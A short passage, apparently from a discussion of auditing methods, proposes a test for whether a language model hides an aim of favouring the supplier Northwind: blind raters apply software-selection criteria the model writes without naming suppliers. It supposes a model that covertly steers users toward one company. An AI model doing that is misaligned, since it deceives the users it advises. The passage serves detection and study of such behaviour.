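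Even if both parts succeed, the auditor has found a bias and part of its cause, but hasn't shown that the model has a hidden aim. A model with an aim should pursue it by other means when the usual one is unavailable. The auditor could therefore ask the model, without naming any supplier, to write criteria for choosing software, and have people who know nothing about the audit apply those criteria to the products. If the criteria favour Northwind's products more than criteria from the earlier version do, that supports the claim of a hidden aim. If they don't, the auditor should report only that the model reacts to Northwind's name.
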